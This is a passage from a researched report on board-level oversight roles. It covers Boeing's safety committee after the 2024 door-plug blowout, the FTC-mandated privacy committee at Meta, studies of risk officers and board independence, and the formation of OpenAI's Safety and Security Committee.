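Courts have reason to set such a high standard for liability. After a disaster, judges see the warning that came true and may underrate the hundreds that did not, so they are poorly placed to decide how many inspections a board should have demanded. If directors had to pay whenever a committee made a poor judgement, few competent people would serve on one. But the high standard means the duty works best against boards that do nothing, so correcting ineffective committees falls mostly to regulators, shareholders and the committees' own members.

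### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. OPB (2025) reports that during a factory repair, Boeing's workers had removed the bolts that held the panel in place and never put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report*.

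The Aerospace Safety Committee was almost four and a half years old when the door plug came off. At the time, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the MAX crashes was finishing its review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews, nearly all of this before the accident. In February 2024 the FAA published the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

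The expert panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had written extensive safety procedures, but many lower-level employees did not understand them or know how to use them. Some employees doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. The panel did most of its work before the accident, so hindsight can't explain these findings. A board committee could easily miss such a disconnect if most of its information came from executives who knew the procedures well.

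The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reached compatible conclusions in June 2025. It found that the probable cause of the door plug blowout was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight (NTSB, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). Boeing had a voluntary safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and reducing them before they cause accidents, but investigators found that it had been inadequate in the two years before the blowout.

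Boeing's process for removing parts during assembly was a known source of trouble. The NTSB called its problems "repetitive and systemic" and faulted the FAA for failing to make sure Boeing fixed them. The safety committee could have asked how often workers removed parts without completing the required record, and how many aircraft had moved on before anyone noticed. Boeing could count both every month, long before a panel came off an aircraft. The committee's minutes from 2022 and 2023 would show whether it saw such figures and what it did with them.

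If the figures never reached the committee, Boeing had repeated its earlier board's reporting failure, even though it now had a committee to receive the reports. If they did reach it, the directors may have pressed managers for a solution or, like BP's committee, accepted a plan. The blowout alone doesn't show which of these happened, because a factory can make a serious mistake even after a board has asked good questions.

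The NTSB wanted everyone at Boeing, not just executives, to understand the safety plan, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. According to CBS News, the NTSB also recommended an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture. An expert panel had already described the problem, so another review could be useful if it went back to the factory and tested whether workers now reported mistakes and got answers.

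The FAA put more immediate pressure on Boeing than the committee did. After the blowout, it capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and kept that limit until October 2025, when it allowed 42. A production cap costs money from the first month, so executives have a reason to address the regulator's concerns. The FAA also requires manufacturers to have safety management systems, but existing manufacturers have until 2027 to comply. As of 2026, the ombudsperson's five-year term is still running.

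### The case for the committees

Defenders of these committees can fairly say that changing how tens of thousands of people work takes longer than appointing directors. Baker's panel acknowledged that a large company struggles to make dramatic changes quickly, and it wanted a monitor for at least five years. Deepwater Horizon exploded about three years after that recommendation. Boeing's committee spent its first years dealing with a grounded aircraft and a pandemic that sharply reduced air travel. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in June 2025 that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but that more remained to be done, according to OPB.

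Accidents that a committee prevents also go unrecorded. If its questions in 2021 led a factory to redesign a risky procedure, and this prevented a crash in 2025, nobody would know. Comparing companies with and without committees would not establish whether they prevent accidents, because companies often create one after a disaster, when they also change executives, spend more on safety and face closer inspection.

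But if we can't see the accidents a committee prevents, we can't credit it for a quiet period either. Baker and colleagues warned that time without a process accident may encourage complacency. In September 2022, after twelve years without a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, a fire at BP's Toledo refinery killed two workers, but neither the fire nor the long gap before it is enough to judge the committee.

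A fairer test would use things the committee could influence and measure within a year or two. At BP these would include overdue inspections and leaks at each refinery, and at Boeing the number of aircraft that left a workstation with incomplete records. A reviewer could also search the minutes for cases where directors saw a bad figure, rejected the managers' explanation and got a different decision. Even a slow change in culture should produce a few such cases before the next accident.

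## The privacy committee on Facebook's board

BP's safety committee learned about the company's refineries mainly from the managers who ran them. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, tried to avoid that weakness by requiring Facebook's board to set up a privacy committee. The committee is the closest precedent for a consumer-protection role at a technology company controlled by its founder. Mark Zuckerberg was chief executive and chairman, and his shares carried extra votes. He kept both jobs even though 68% of the other shareholders voted in May 2019 to change the board's structure, according to Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy*.

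Under a 2012 FTC order, Facebook had promised not to mislead users about privacy, to run a privacy programme and to have an outside firm assess it every two years. In March 2018, news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data from millions of users through a personality quiz. The FTC then alleged that Facebook had broken the order, mainly by letting app developers collect information that users thought only their friends could see. Apps that spent enough on Facebook advertising could collect excessive data, while others lost access.

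Facebook settled in July 2019 without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), it paid $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. A federal judge approved the deal in April 2020, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the new terms into force on 27 April for at least 20 years.

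### Who appoints, and who can remove

Only independent directors can sit on the privacy committee, and they must be able to understand privacy policies and compliance programmes. The committee meets at least four times a year. Each quarter, managers must brief it on new material risks and on any they reported earlier that persist, so a problem can't drop out of the reports as overdue inspections did at BP.

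The board can't nominate a director, or add or remove a member of the privacy committee, without the recommendation of a separate nominating committee, also made up of independent directors. Facebook also had to change its charter so that removing a director for good-faith work on the privacy committee takes two thirds of shareholders' votes. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), the three commissioners who approved the settlement, wrote in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* that this was more than Zuckerberg controlled.

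These protections have gaps. The two-thirds rule covers removal, but the order does not require anyone to renominate a difficult member when their term ends. The nominating committee also decides which directors count as independent, and its own members must be independent.

The committee's most unusual power is over who runs and who assesses the privacy programme. It approves the compliance officers who run the programme, and Facebook can't remove one without a majority of the committee. The same rules apply to the assessor, the outside firm that examines the programme, except that the FTC must also approve Facebook's choice. The assessor can't base its findings mainly on managers' assurances, and it meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers present.

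Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects, and that they know of no serious breach that Facebook has neither corrected nor disclosed. Each year they must also certify compliance with the whole order. They can personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate.

This resembles the Senior Managers Regime but is much weaker. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca of TSB for failing to check what his supplier told him, although it did not find him dishonest. Under the FTC's order, Zuckerberg may rely on what he personally knows, certificates from his staff, summaries of the quarterly privacy reports and any serious issues in incident reports. The criminal statute the majority cited punishes people who knowingly lie. So a chief executive who reads an incomplete summary and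 asks no questions can sign with little personal risk.

### One feature on its way to the committee

If Facebook built a feature that showed teenagers which classmates were nearby, it would have to write a privacy review statement before launch, because a product aimed at minors presents a material privacy risk under the order. The statement would describe the location data the feature would collect, what users would be told, the risks and the safeguards. It would also have to list any safeguards the company knew about and rejected, with reasons.

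If the product team considered showing only a neighbourhood but chose the exact street because more teenagers used the feature that way, it has to write that down. That record is probably the most useful document in the arrangement, because it shows a choice between privacy and growth while someone can still change it.

Suppose Facebook approves the feature and launches it on 10 January. After the quarter ends, a compliance officer includes the statement in a report to Zuckerberg and the assessor, and the FTC can ask for a copy. If the committee meets on 10 May, the assessor must have the full statement by 19 April. That gives the assessor three weeks to test, for example, whether Facebook keeps a teenager's location after she turns the feature off. At the meeting, the assessor discusses its findings with the directors and managers, and then with the directors alone.

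By then the feature has been live for four months. The order doesn't entitle the directors to see the statement or let them stop the feature. They can press managers to change the feature, and they can block an attempt to fire the assessor for raising the issue. Zuckerberg's certificate for the quarter is due by the day of the meeting, so he can sign it before he hears what the assessor told the committee.

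Facebook must report some failures sooner. If it confirms that an outside developer misused the data of 500 or more people, it must tell the FTC and the assessor within 30 days. But this requirement covers outsiders who break Facebook's rules, so a leak caused by Facebook's own faulty code wouldn't clearly count.

### The paper trail

The three Republican commissioners voted in favour and the two Democrats voted against. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, argued that Facebook had broken the 2012 order because its advertising business made money from collecting data. He wrote that the new order left that business unchanged and still let Facebook decide how much to collect "as long as it creates a paper trail". He also pointed out that PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook's privacy programme while the violations were happening, so another assessor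 paid by Facebook might miss violations too.

Chopra also objected to the immunity in the settlement. The settlement resolved claims that Facebook's officers and directors had violated the 2012 order, along with other consumer-protection claims the FTC already knew about. He thought Facebook had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files, and he saw no testimony that justified giving the officers immunity.

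The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, thought the FTC should have gone to court. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine* notes that Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty leaked. Investors may have been relieved that it wasn't larger, but the rise hardly suggests that they expected the company to earn much less from data.

The majority replied that the FTC is a law enforcement agency and can only get what it can win in court or negotiate. Facebook's board structure was legal, so a judge would probably not have ordered a privacy committee. Courts had also been cautious about large penalties. In a case against the broadcaster Dish Network, the theoretical maximum was over $727 billion, but the judge awarded $168 million. The majority thought Congress should decide how much data companies may collect.

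Simons and colleagues are persuasive about what the FTC could have won, but that doesn't answer Chopra's claim that the settlement would fail to change Facebook's incentives. They conceded that the settlement couldn't guarantee an end to privacy failures. They were relying on several people seeing the same information, so that somebody would raise the alarm and Zuckerberg would find it harder to claim ignorance.

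Chopra was too dismissive of some of the terms, though. Facebook could no longer target advertising using phone numbers that people had provided for account security. It also had to punish developers according to the harm they did, regardless of how much they spent on advertising, a requirement that directly addressed one of the worst practices in the case.

He was right on the larger question of how much data to collect. The privacy programme focuses on risks of *unauthorised* access, collection and use. The committee could comply fully with the order without ever discussing whether Facebook should collect teenagers' locations to sell advertising, as long as the company disclosed the practice and had any consent it needed.

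### The first assessment

Facebook and the authorities chose Protiviti, a consulting firm, as the assessor. Its first report covered 25 October 2020 to 22 April 2021. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that autumn, sent the report to the FTC on 1 July 2021. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in May 2023, gives the agency's account of the report.

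Protiviti found that the main foundations of the privacy programme were in place, but that its gaps and weaknesses meant "substantial additional work is required". The FTC considered the problems with outside developers particularly significant because the same area had led to the earlier case. It redacted most of the details from the public version, including the number of gaps, so outsiders can't tell how many were serious and how many only involved missing paperwork. But the FTC's supporting findings on the programme run to more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs.

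The FTC itself also alleged that, between April 2018 and June 2020, some apps kept receiving new private data about users who had not opened them for 90 days, although Meta had said it would cut off this access. It further alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids, a service for children under 13, let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

Meta had fixed the Messenger Kids errors by July 2019, before it was required to have a privacy committee, and most of the problem with inactive apps also came before the new order took effect, so neither is much evidence of how the committee worked. Protiviti's report is a better test, but an early one. American Action Forum, a policy institute, complained that the FTC was relying on the first of a series of reports, with another probably due within months. That is a fair objection to using the findings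 to describe Meta in 2023, but a less convincing defence of Meta in 2021, when it had already had a privacy programme under FTC order for almost nine years.

The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from data about under-18s. It also wanted to stop Meta releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have added a power to stop launches, which the 2019 order lacked, but the assessor would have held it instead of the directors.

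The legal commentary *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors data* (2023) objected that the assessor would become "the master of all new launches". The worry is reasonable because a company of Meta's size will nearly always have some gap, and the proposal would delay a harmless menu change as well as a feature that tracks children. A power to stop only products with material privacy risks would have been easier to defend.

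### Meta's answer and the fight over jurisdiction

Meta called the action a "political stunt" (JD Supra, 2023) and said it had spent vast resources on an "industry-leading privacy program" (Insurance Journal, 2023). These statements largely fail to address Protiviti's findings, since a company can spend heavily on a programme that still has serious gaps.

Meta's legal objection was that the FTC had no authority to rewrite the settlement in this way. The commissioners addressed that argument in January 2025 in their *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, but the dispute continued in federal court. On 12 November 2026, more than five years after Protiviti's first report, Meta's lawyer told a judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton,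 2026).

### The shareholders' trial

Meta's shareholders brought a different complaint against the directors, based partly on the same Delaware duty of oversight that Boeing's shareholders had used. They accused the board of failing to stop repeated privacy violations and claimed that Facebook had overpaid in the $5 billion FTC settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. Chopra thought the settlement was too small, but like the shareholders, he suspected that the immunity was worth a lot to the people who received it.

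The case went to trial on 16 July 2025 and was the first of its kind to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had to testify. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the shareholders had sought at least $7 billion and got $190 million, less than 3% of that amount.

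Insurers are paying the settlement, and the money goes to Meta after lawyers' fees. Meta also agreed to tighten its privacy monitoring, protect employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors covering conflicts of interest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The court approved the settlement in 2026.

The case mostly concerned conduct from before the privacy committee existed, so it does not show how well the committee worked. It did produce a lot of evidence about the earlier board. PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for 190 million over privacy failures* reports that the shareholders obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg. Because the case settled, no judge used that evidence to decide what each director had known.

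### What most board committees lack

A board can ordinarily abolish its own committees, but Meta can't abolish its privacy committee before 2040 without a change to the FTC order. By contrast, the FCA was able to drop its request for Consumer Duty champions after 19 months. The committee's members are also partly protected from a controlling shareholder.

There is much clearer evidence that the assessor and the regulator's access were valuable. Protiviti, the assessor, had to test Meta's privacy programme itself, and it reported its criticisms to the FTC, which can demand documents, question people under oath and interview any employee who agrees to talk. Without Protiviti's report, the FTC would have had little basis for saying that the programme was inadequate.

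The committee may have made it harder for Meta to replace an assessor it disliked, but its influence is otherwise hard to see. The public version of the FTC's 2023 order to show cause doesn't mention the committee, even though Protiviti's review covered months in which it should have met two or three times. The FTC could ask for the committee's minutes to find out whether the directors knew about the gaps before Protiviti reported them, and whether they made managers fix any.

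A later settlement, between Meta and 29 states over alleged harm to children and teenagers, is more open to the public. A court approved it in August 2026, and Meta expects to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years. Meta and a committee of the states will choose an auditor together, and the auditor will publish summaries of its reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Parents will be able to read at least part of the auditor's findings without waiting for a regulator to bring another case.

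## What makes a board role change decisions or become box-ticking

Meta's privacy committee has more legal protection than most board committees, but its outside assessor produced most of the visible results. The table compares the committee with the other roles in regulated industries. It shows BP's safety committee as it was before the Texas City explosion.

| Role | Who holds it | Harm covered | Main source of information | What it can stop | Risk to the holder after a failure | Answers to |
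|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty champion | Independent non-executive, where possible | Bad outcomes for retail customers | Managers' reports | Nothing alone | No added liability | The board |
| Senior manager at a bank | Mostly executives | Rule breaches in an assigned area | Own staff and suppliers | Work within their own authority | Fine or ban for failing to take reasonable steps | The firm and its regulators |
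| Maternity safety champion | Non-executive, often paired with an executive | Harm to mothers and babies | Ward staff, families, monthly figures | Nothing alone | No added liability | The hospital trust's board |
| BP safety committee | Non-executives | Safety, environmental and ethical failures | Managers' annual reports | Could press managers and the board | Shareholders' votes | The board |
| Boeing safety committee | Directors | Unsafe design, manufacture or operation of aircraft | Executives, probably | Can press managers and the board | Lawsuits that must prove bad faith | The board |
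| Meta privacy committee | Independent directors | Unauthorised access to, or collection and use of, data | Managers and an outside assessor | Removal of the assessor or compliance officers | Lawsuits that must prove bad faith | The board |

Bank executives are the only people in the table who can halt something on their own authority, and they also have business targets. The independent directors have no such targets, but they can mostly only ask questions and make recommendations. When a company changed course quickly, someone outside the board had usually forced it to, as the FAA did when it capped Boeing's production.

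Most people in these roles also learn about problems from the managers they oversee. The exceptions are the maternity champion, who can talk to midwives, and Meta's committee, which can meet its assessor without managers present.

### How a role becomes a formality

Checking that someone holds a role is easier and much faster than finding out whether they changed a decision, so reviewers can easily end up judging the role by the appointment alone. For example, the FCA praised one financial group for appointing two Consumer Duty champions six months before the Duty took effect, when neither could yet have done much.

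The holder of the role then needs information from people who care how it looks. Before TSB's computer migration, the directors' papers left out the letter in which the supplier admitted that some tests were unfinished. Managers also favour what they can count. BP's personal injury rates were falling while leaks increased at one refinery and overdue inspections at another.

Directors also have limited time. By 2021, English hospital boards had champions for as many as 18 subjects. A champion or committee that can't stop anything also has little bargaining power. Under the FTC's order, Facebook could launch a product months before its privacy committee discussed it.

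If nobody outside checks the work, everyone involved can sincerely believe the role is effective even if it isn't. Until a BP refinery exploded, the company's committee relied on managers to judge whether their own fixes worked.

Some scholars think firms have good reasons to settle for box-ticking. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in 1992 that vague civil rights laws led American employers to create offices and procedures that displayed respect for the law, whether or not managers treated anyone differently. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, was harsher in 2003 about "cosmetic compliance", arguing that firms have reason to build internal compliance structures even if these do little to reduce misconduct, because courts and regulators give firms credit for having them. Delaware's duty of oversight is open to this criticism.

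Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) explains why outside checks can also become box-ticking. Auditors often can't inspect the thing that matters, so they inspect the system for managing it, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people. BP's auditors often did much the same with its refinery safety systems.

These arguments explain why a firm might want a box-ticking role, but the person appointed may still take it seriously. The champion at Standard Life read every document sent to customers, despite having no more formal power than a less diligent champion would have.

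### When accountability improves judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how people behave when they expect to explain their decisions to others. He told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps when people respect their audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

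People who know what their audience wants can save effort by agreeing with it, while those who don't know have to anticipate objections from several directions and may find a real flaw while doing so. After a decision, people have a position to defend. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's earlier work, reports his view that accountability at this stage can make many biases worse.

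Boardrooms often don't meet these conditions. A chief executive who opens the discussion by recommending a launch signals which answer is welcome, and an annual report mostly concerns decisions that managers have already made. A board could do better by hearing from the safety engineer and the head of sales before the chair or chief executive gives an opinion. This is similar to the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organisation argue their cases while the leaders keep their views to themselves. Tetlock thought that method worth investigating.

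Laboratory results may not carry over to companies, but *Do the Right Thing* tested professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. A simulated meeting is still very different from a board deciding whether to ground an aircraft.

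It also matters whether people answer for their reasoning or for their results. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock drew this distinction in a 1999 review, and *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* later tested it on forecasters. Forecasters who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, and those who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for reasoning alone. The reasonable steps test mostly assesses a manager's reasoning, which is fair to unlucky managers, but the forecasting results suggest that boards should also track outcomes.

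Board minutes are limited evidence of whether a board role changes decisions, because a director who asks a safety question so that it will be recorded may look the same in them as one who wants the answer. According to a discussion of intelligence analysts published by the National Academies, accountability can change what people say they think without changing how they think.

### Standing matters more than the title

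The best-known statistical study of the subject, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), covered 72 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1995 to 2010. It scored each company on six things: whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, whether any independent director on the risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

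The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the typical bank, this was 4.7%. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year. For the typical bank, that would mean an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%.

Many banks had a chief risk officer but gave the role little importance. The banks had one in 81% of the yearly observations, but the officer was among the five best paid in only 21%. In 69% of observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

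Cautious banks might both avoid risk and promote their risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, and still found a link between stronger risk controls and lower risk. They accept that a bank may cut its risks and strengthen its controls together after a bad experience, and that it is very difficult to distinguish this from the controls themselves reducing risk.

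The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the financial crisis, allowed a cleaner test because the Act and its rules forced some banks to create these roles. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Risk fell after the law passed, but it fell no further at the 14 banks that had to set up a risk committee than at 38 that already had one. At four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer, risk rose relative to the comparison group by 23% of the median.

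Four banks are too few to show that risk officers are harmful. Fourteen is also a small number, and the study could easily have missed an improvement as modest as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found. The two studies are also compatible if improvement depends on the overseer's rank, pay and experience, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues mainly measured whether the committee or officer existed. One explanation they offer is that banks may have complied without giving either any power.

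### Independent directors and injuries

Studies of workplace injuries have much larger samples. In 2003 the main American stock exchanges began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compared companies that had to change their boards with others that already complied, using almost 35,000 yearly observations of individual workplaces (Safety+Health, *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*). They report that injury and illness rates at the companies that had to change fell by 9% of the average relative to the comparison group, and the likelihood of a safety violation fell by 17% (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, 2024).

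The companies that had to change spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review of 80 studies, warns that such pay schemes sometimes lead to underreporting, so unrecorded injuries could account for part of the 9% fall. The drop in violations is harder to explain by underreporting.

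There are other reasons to be cautious about Guo and Wang's findings. Before the reform, the affected companies had nearly 4.4 more cases per 100 workers each year, so they had more room to improve. Another team studying the same era of reform found that injuries instead rose at firms that moved to independent boards. The gains Guo and Wang found also appeared mainly where long-term, employee-friendly investors held larger stakes, so independent directors may do little for workers or customers if the shareholders who elect them don't care about those groups.

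None of these studies isolates the effect of a board safety committee on injuries or product recalls. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 49 studies and found none that tested how a board's activities affect safety. The newer review by Lloyd's Register Foundation covers senior managers more than boards, and only one of its 80 studies was a randomised trial.

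### Why the cause is hard to find

Simple comparisons can make a useful committee look harmful. In *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2018) found that firms with a board-level technology committee were more likely than others to report a breach in a given year between 2005 and 2014. The link came mainly from young committees and weakened as committees became established.

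One explanation is that firms set up oversight after something goes wrong. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises research finding that firms that had suffered breaches were more likely to write technology oversight into their audit committees' charters. BP reconstituted its safety committee the year after Texas City, and Boeing created one after two crashes.

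Committees may also uncover harm that firms would otherwise miss. *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) linked technology committees to detecting and reporting more breaches. A preliminary study, *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023), found that firms with these committees identified breaches sooner. Better detection can make recorded breaches rise even when actual breaches fall. For example, a company might suffer ten breaches a year and notice four, then suffer eight and notice six after its new committee pays for better monitoring.

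Comparing each firm with itself over time removes some of these distortions. Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, used 70,606 yearly observations of firms from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. In the simple comparison, most kinds of board oversight were associated with more breaches. After Frank controlled for fixed differences between firms, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer. That result could still reflect firms hiring better security teams in the same year they created the committees.

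Expertise may matter here as it did in banking. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Among larger firms, breaches were less likely if the chief executive had worked in technology and if directors had ties to technology companies.

In other settings the bias is in the opposite direction, because careful firms appoint more overseers. HSE's *Health and safety responsibilities of company directors and management board members* covers three surveys of large British organisations, in which the share reporting that someone at board level directed health and safety rose from 58% in 2001 to 66% in 2003 and 79% in 2005. An earlier report on the surveys, which Ebbevi and colleagues cite, found such direction more common at top-performing companies, but that may be because good companies are more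 likely to arrange it.

The surveys also don't show how well boards did the job. According to HRZone, a later survey found that 25% of directors knew of the official guidance on leading health and safety and half of those, or one in eight directors overall, had read it. However, this survey included small organisations, where awareness was lower. Pitcher notes that a construction union's report claimed action by directors reduced accidents by 25% on average, but the union was campaigning on the subject and its figure doesn't show what caused the reduction.

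### Scapegoats and defensive managers

According to some of the works that Ebbevi and colleagues reviewed, a named safety director can become a scapegoat. Punishment was rare in Britain, where the union's report put convictions of directors and senior managers for health and safety offences at about seven a year, in a period when more than 200 workers a year died. These figures don't show whether the right people were convicted. The risk of scapegoating is a weak objection to a post with real authority, such as Carlos Abarca's at TSB, but a stronger one to a role whose holder takes the blame without having any control.

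Steve Pointer of the manufacturers' body EEF, quoted in Personnel Today, raises the other standing objection, that naming one safety director lets the other directors forget about safety. EEF's members would have had to make these appointments, so he was not a neutral source. But research on banks gives his objection some support. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer and attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks.

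Some evidence suggests that personal liability does more than make managers defensive. In 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that executives who don't sit on the board owe shareholders the same duties as directors, which made lawsuits against them more likely. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compares workplaces of companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces of companies incorporated elsewhere, from 2006 to 2011. After the ruling, injury rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8% to 11% relative to the others.

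The effect was larger at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board, so the ruling newly exposed all of them to liability. It was also larger where those executives were well paid relative to the chief executive and where the company already had a system for managing risk, but smaller where money was tight. We would expect this pattern if liability changes the behaviour of people who have the means to act.

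The injury figures come from employers, so frightened managers might have reported fewer injuries. However, Shen and colleagues cite research showing that finance chiefs who didn't sit on the board disclosed bad news earlier after the same ruling. The financial crisis is another possible explanation, though the two groups of companies did not differ significantly in profitability, share returns or job growth around that time.

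Directors' opinions also give the objection little support. In the HSE surveys, most directors thought it would be useful to define their duties in law. Only a small minority raised the worry, unprompted, that this would deter people from becoming directors or turn safety into managing liability. The directors' answers carry some weight because they would have faced the new duties.

Liability probably makes managers more cautious, as half the firms in the PRA's survey said of their industry. That is a drawback if a bank turns away customers it could safely serve, but at a factory with a dangerous production line, more caution is the purpose of the rule.

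### Features that recur where a role had an effect

The evidence for these features varies a great deal:

- An overseer with high rank, good pay and knowledge of the subject. The evidence is moderate, because the link in banks holds within the same bank over time but may not be causal.
- Personal liability for executives who control the work. The evidence is moderate. It rests mainly on one large study of injuries, and fines under Britain's regime are rare and slow.
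- Independent directors backed by investors who value safety. The evidence is mixed, since studies of the same era of reform disagree.
- Information that doesn't pass through the managers concerned. The evidence comes only from cases, and they point both ways: Meta's assessor gave a regulator something to act on, while Nottingham's outside reviews changed little.
- Measures that give warning before an accident. The evidence is weak. BP's experience shows what can happen without them, but none of the cases documents a board using them to prevent a disaster.
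- Power to stop a product or make delay expensive. The evidence is reasonable for regulators, given Boeing's production cap, but there is almost none for boards because none of these champions or committees could halt a product alone.

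## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a board committee, formed in May 2024, that can halt a product. None of the champions or committees in older industries had this power. Six months before the committee was formed, OpenAI's board had found it hard to use a formal power against a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep.

### Five days in November 2023

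In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its directors served the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Investors in the commercial arm could not vote the directors out. On 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

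Altman returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then gave up their seats.

Some of the reasons for Altman's dismissal came out in 2026, when a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk went to trial. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, accused Altman of telling one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Former directors also questioned his honesty (Bloomberg Law, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*,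 2026). The jury sided with Altman (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss him, because Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

The directors used their legal power to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. His removal was a harsh test of a board's power, because the directors had explained themselves badly and sacking a chief executive threatens employees' jobs and shares. A narrower power, such as delaying one model for a month, may be easier to use because it threatens much less.

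### From the chief executive's committee to an independent one

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). According to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024), Altman had dismantled a team working on AI safety a few weeks before. Six of the committee's nine members were Altman and five of his senior staff. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

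Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. OpenAI added Zico Kolter to the board and the committee on 8 August (OpenAI, 2024). Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI systems safe and robust. He is the sort of specialist director that the Chemical Safety Board had wanted at BP.

On 16 September the board made the committee independent, with Kolter as chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names the other members as Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the 2023 dismissal still on the board. Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and the employees left with him. Hospital boards in England had a similar problem when chief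 nurses served as maternity champions.

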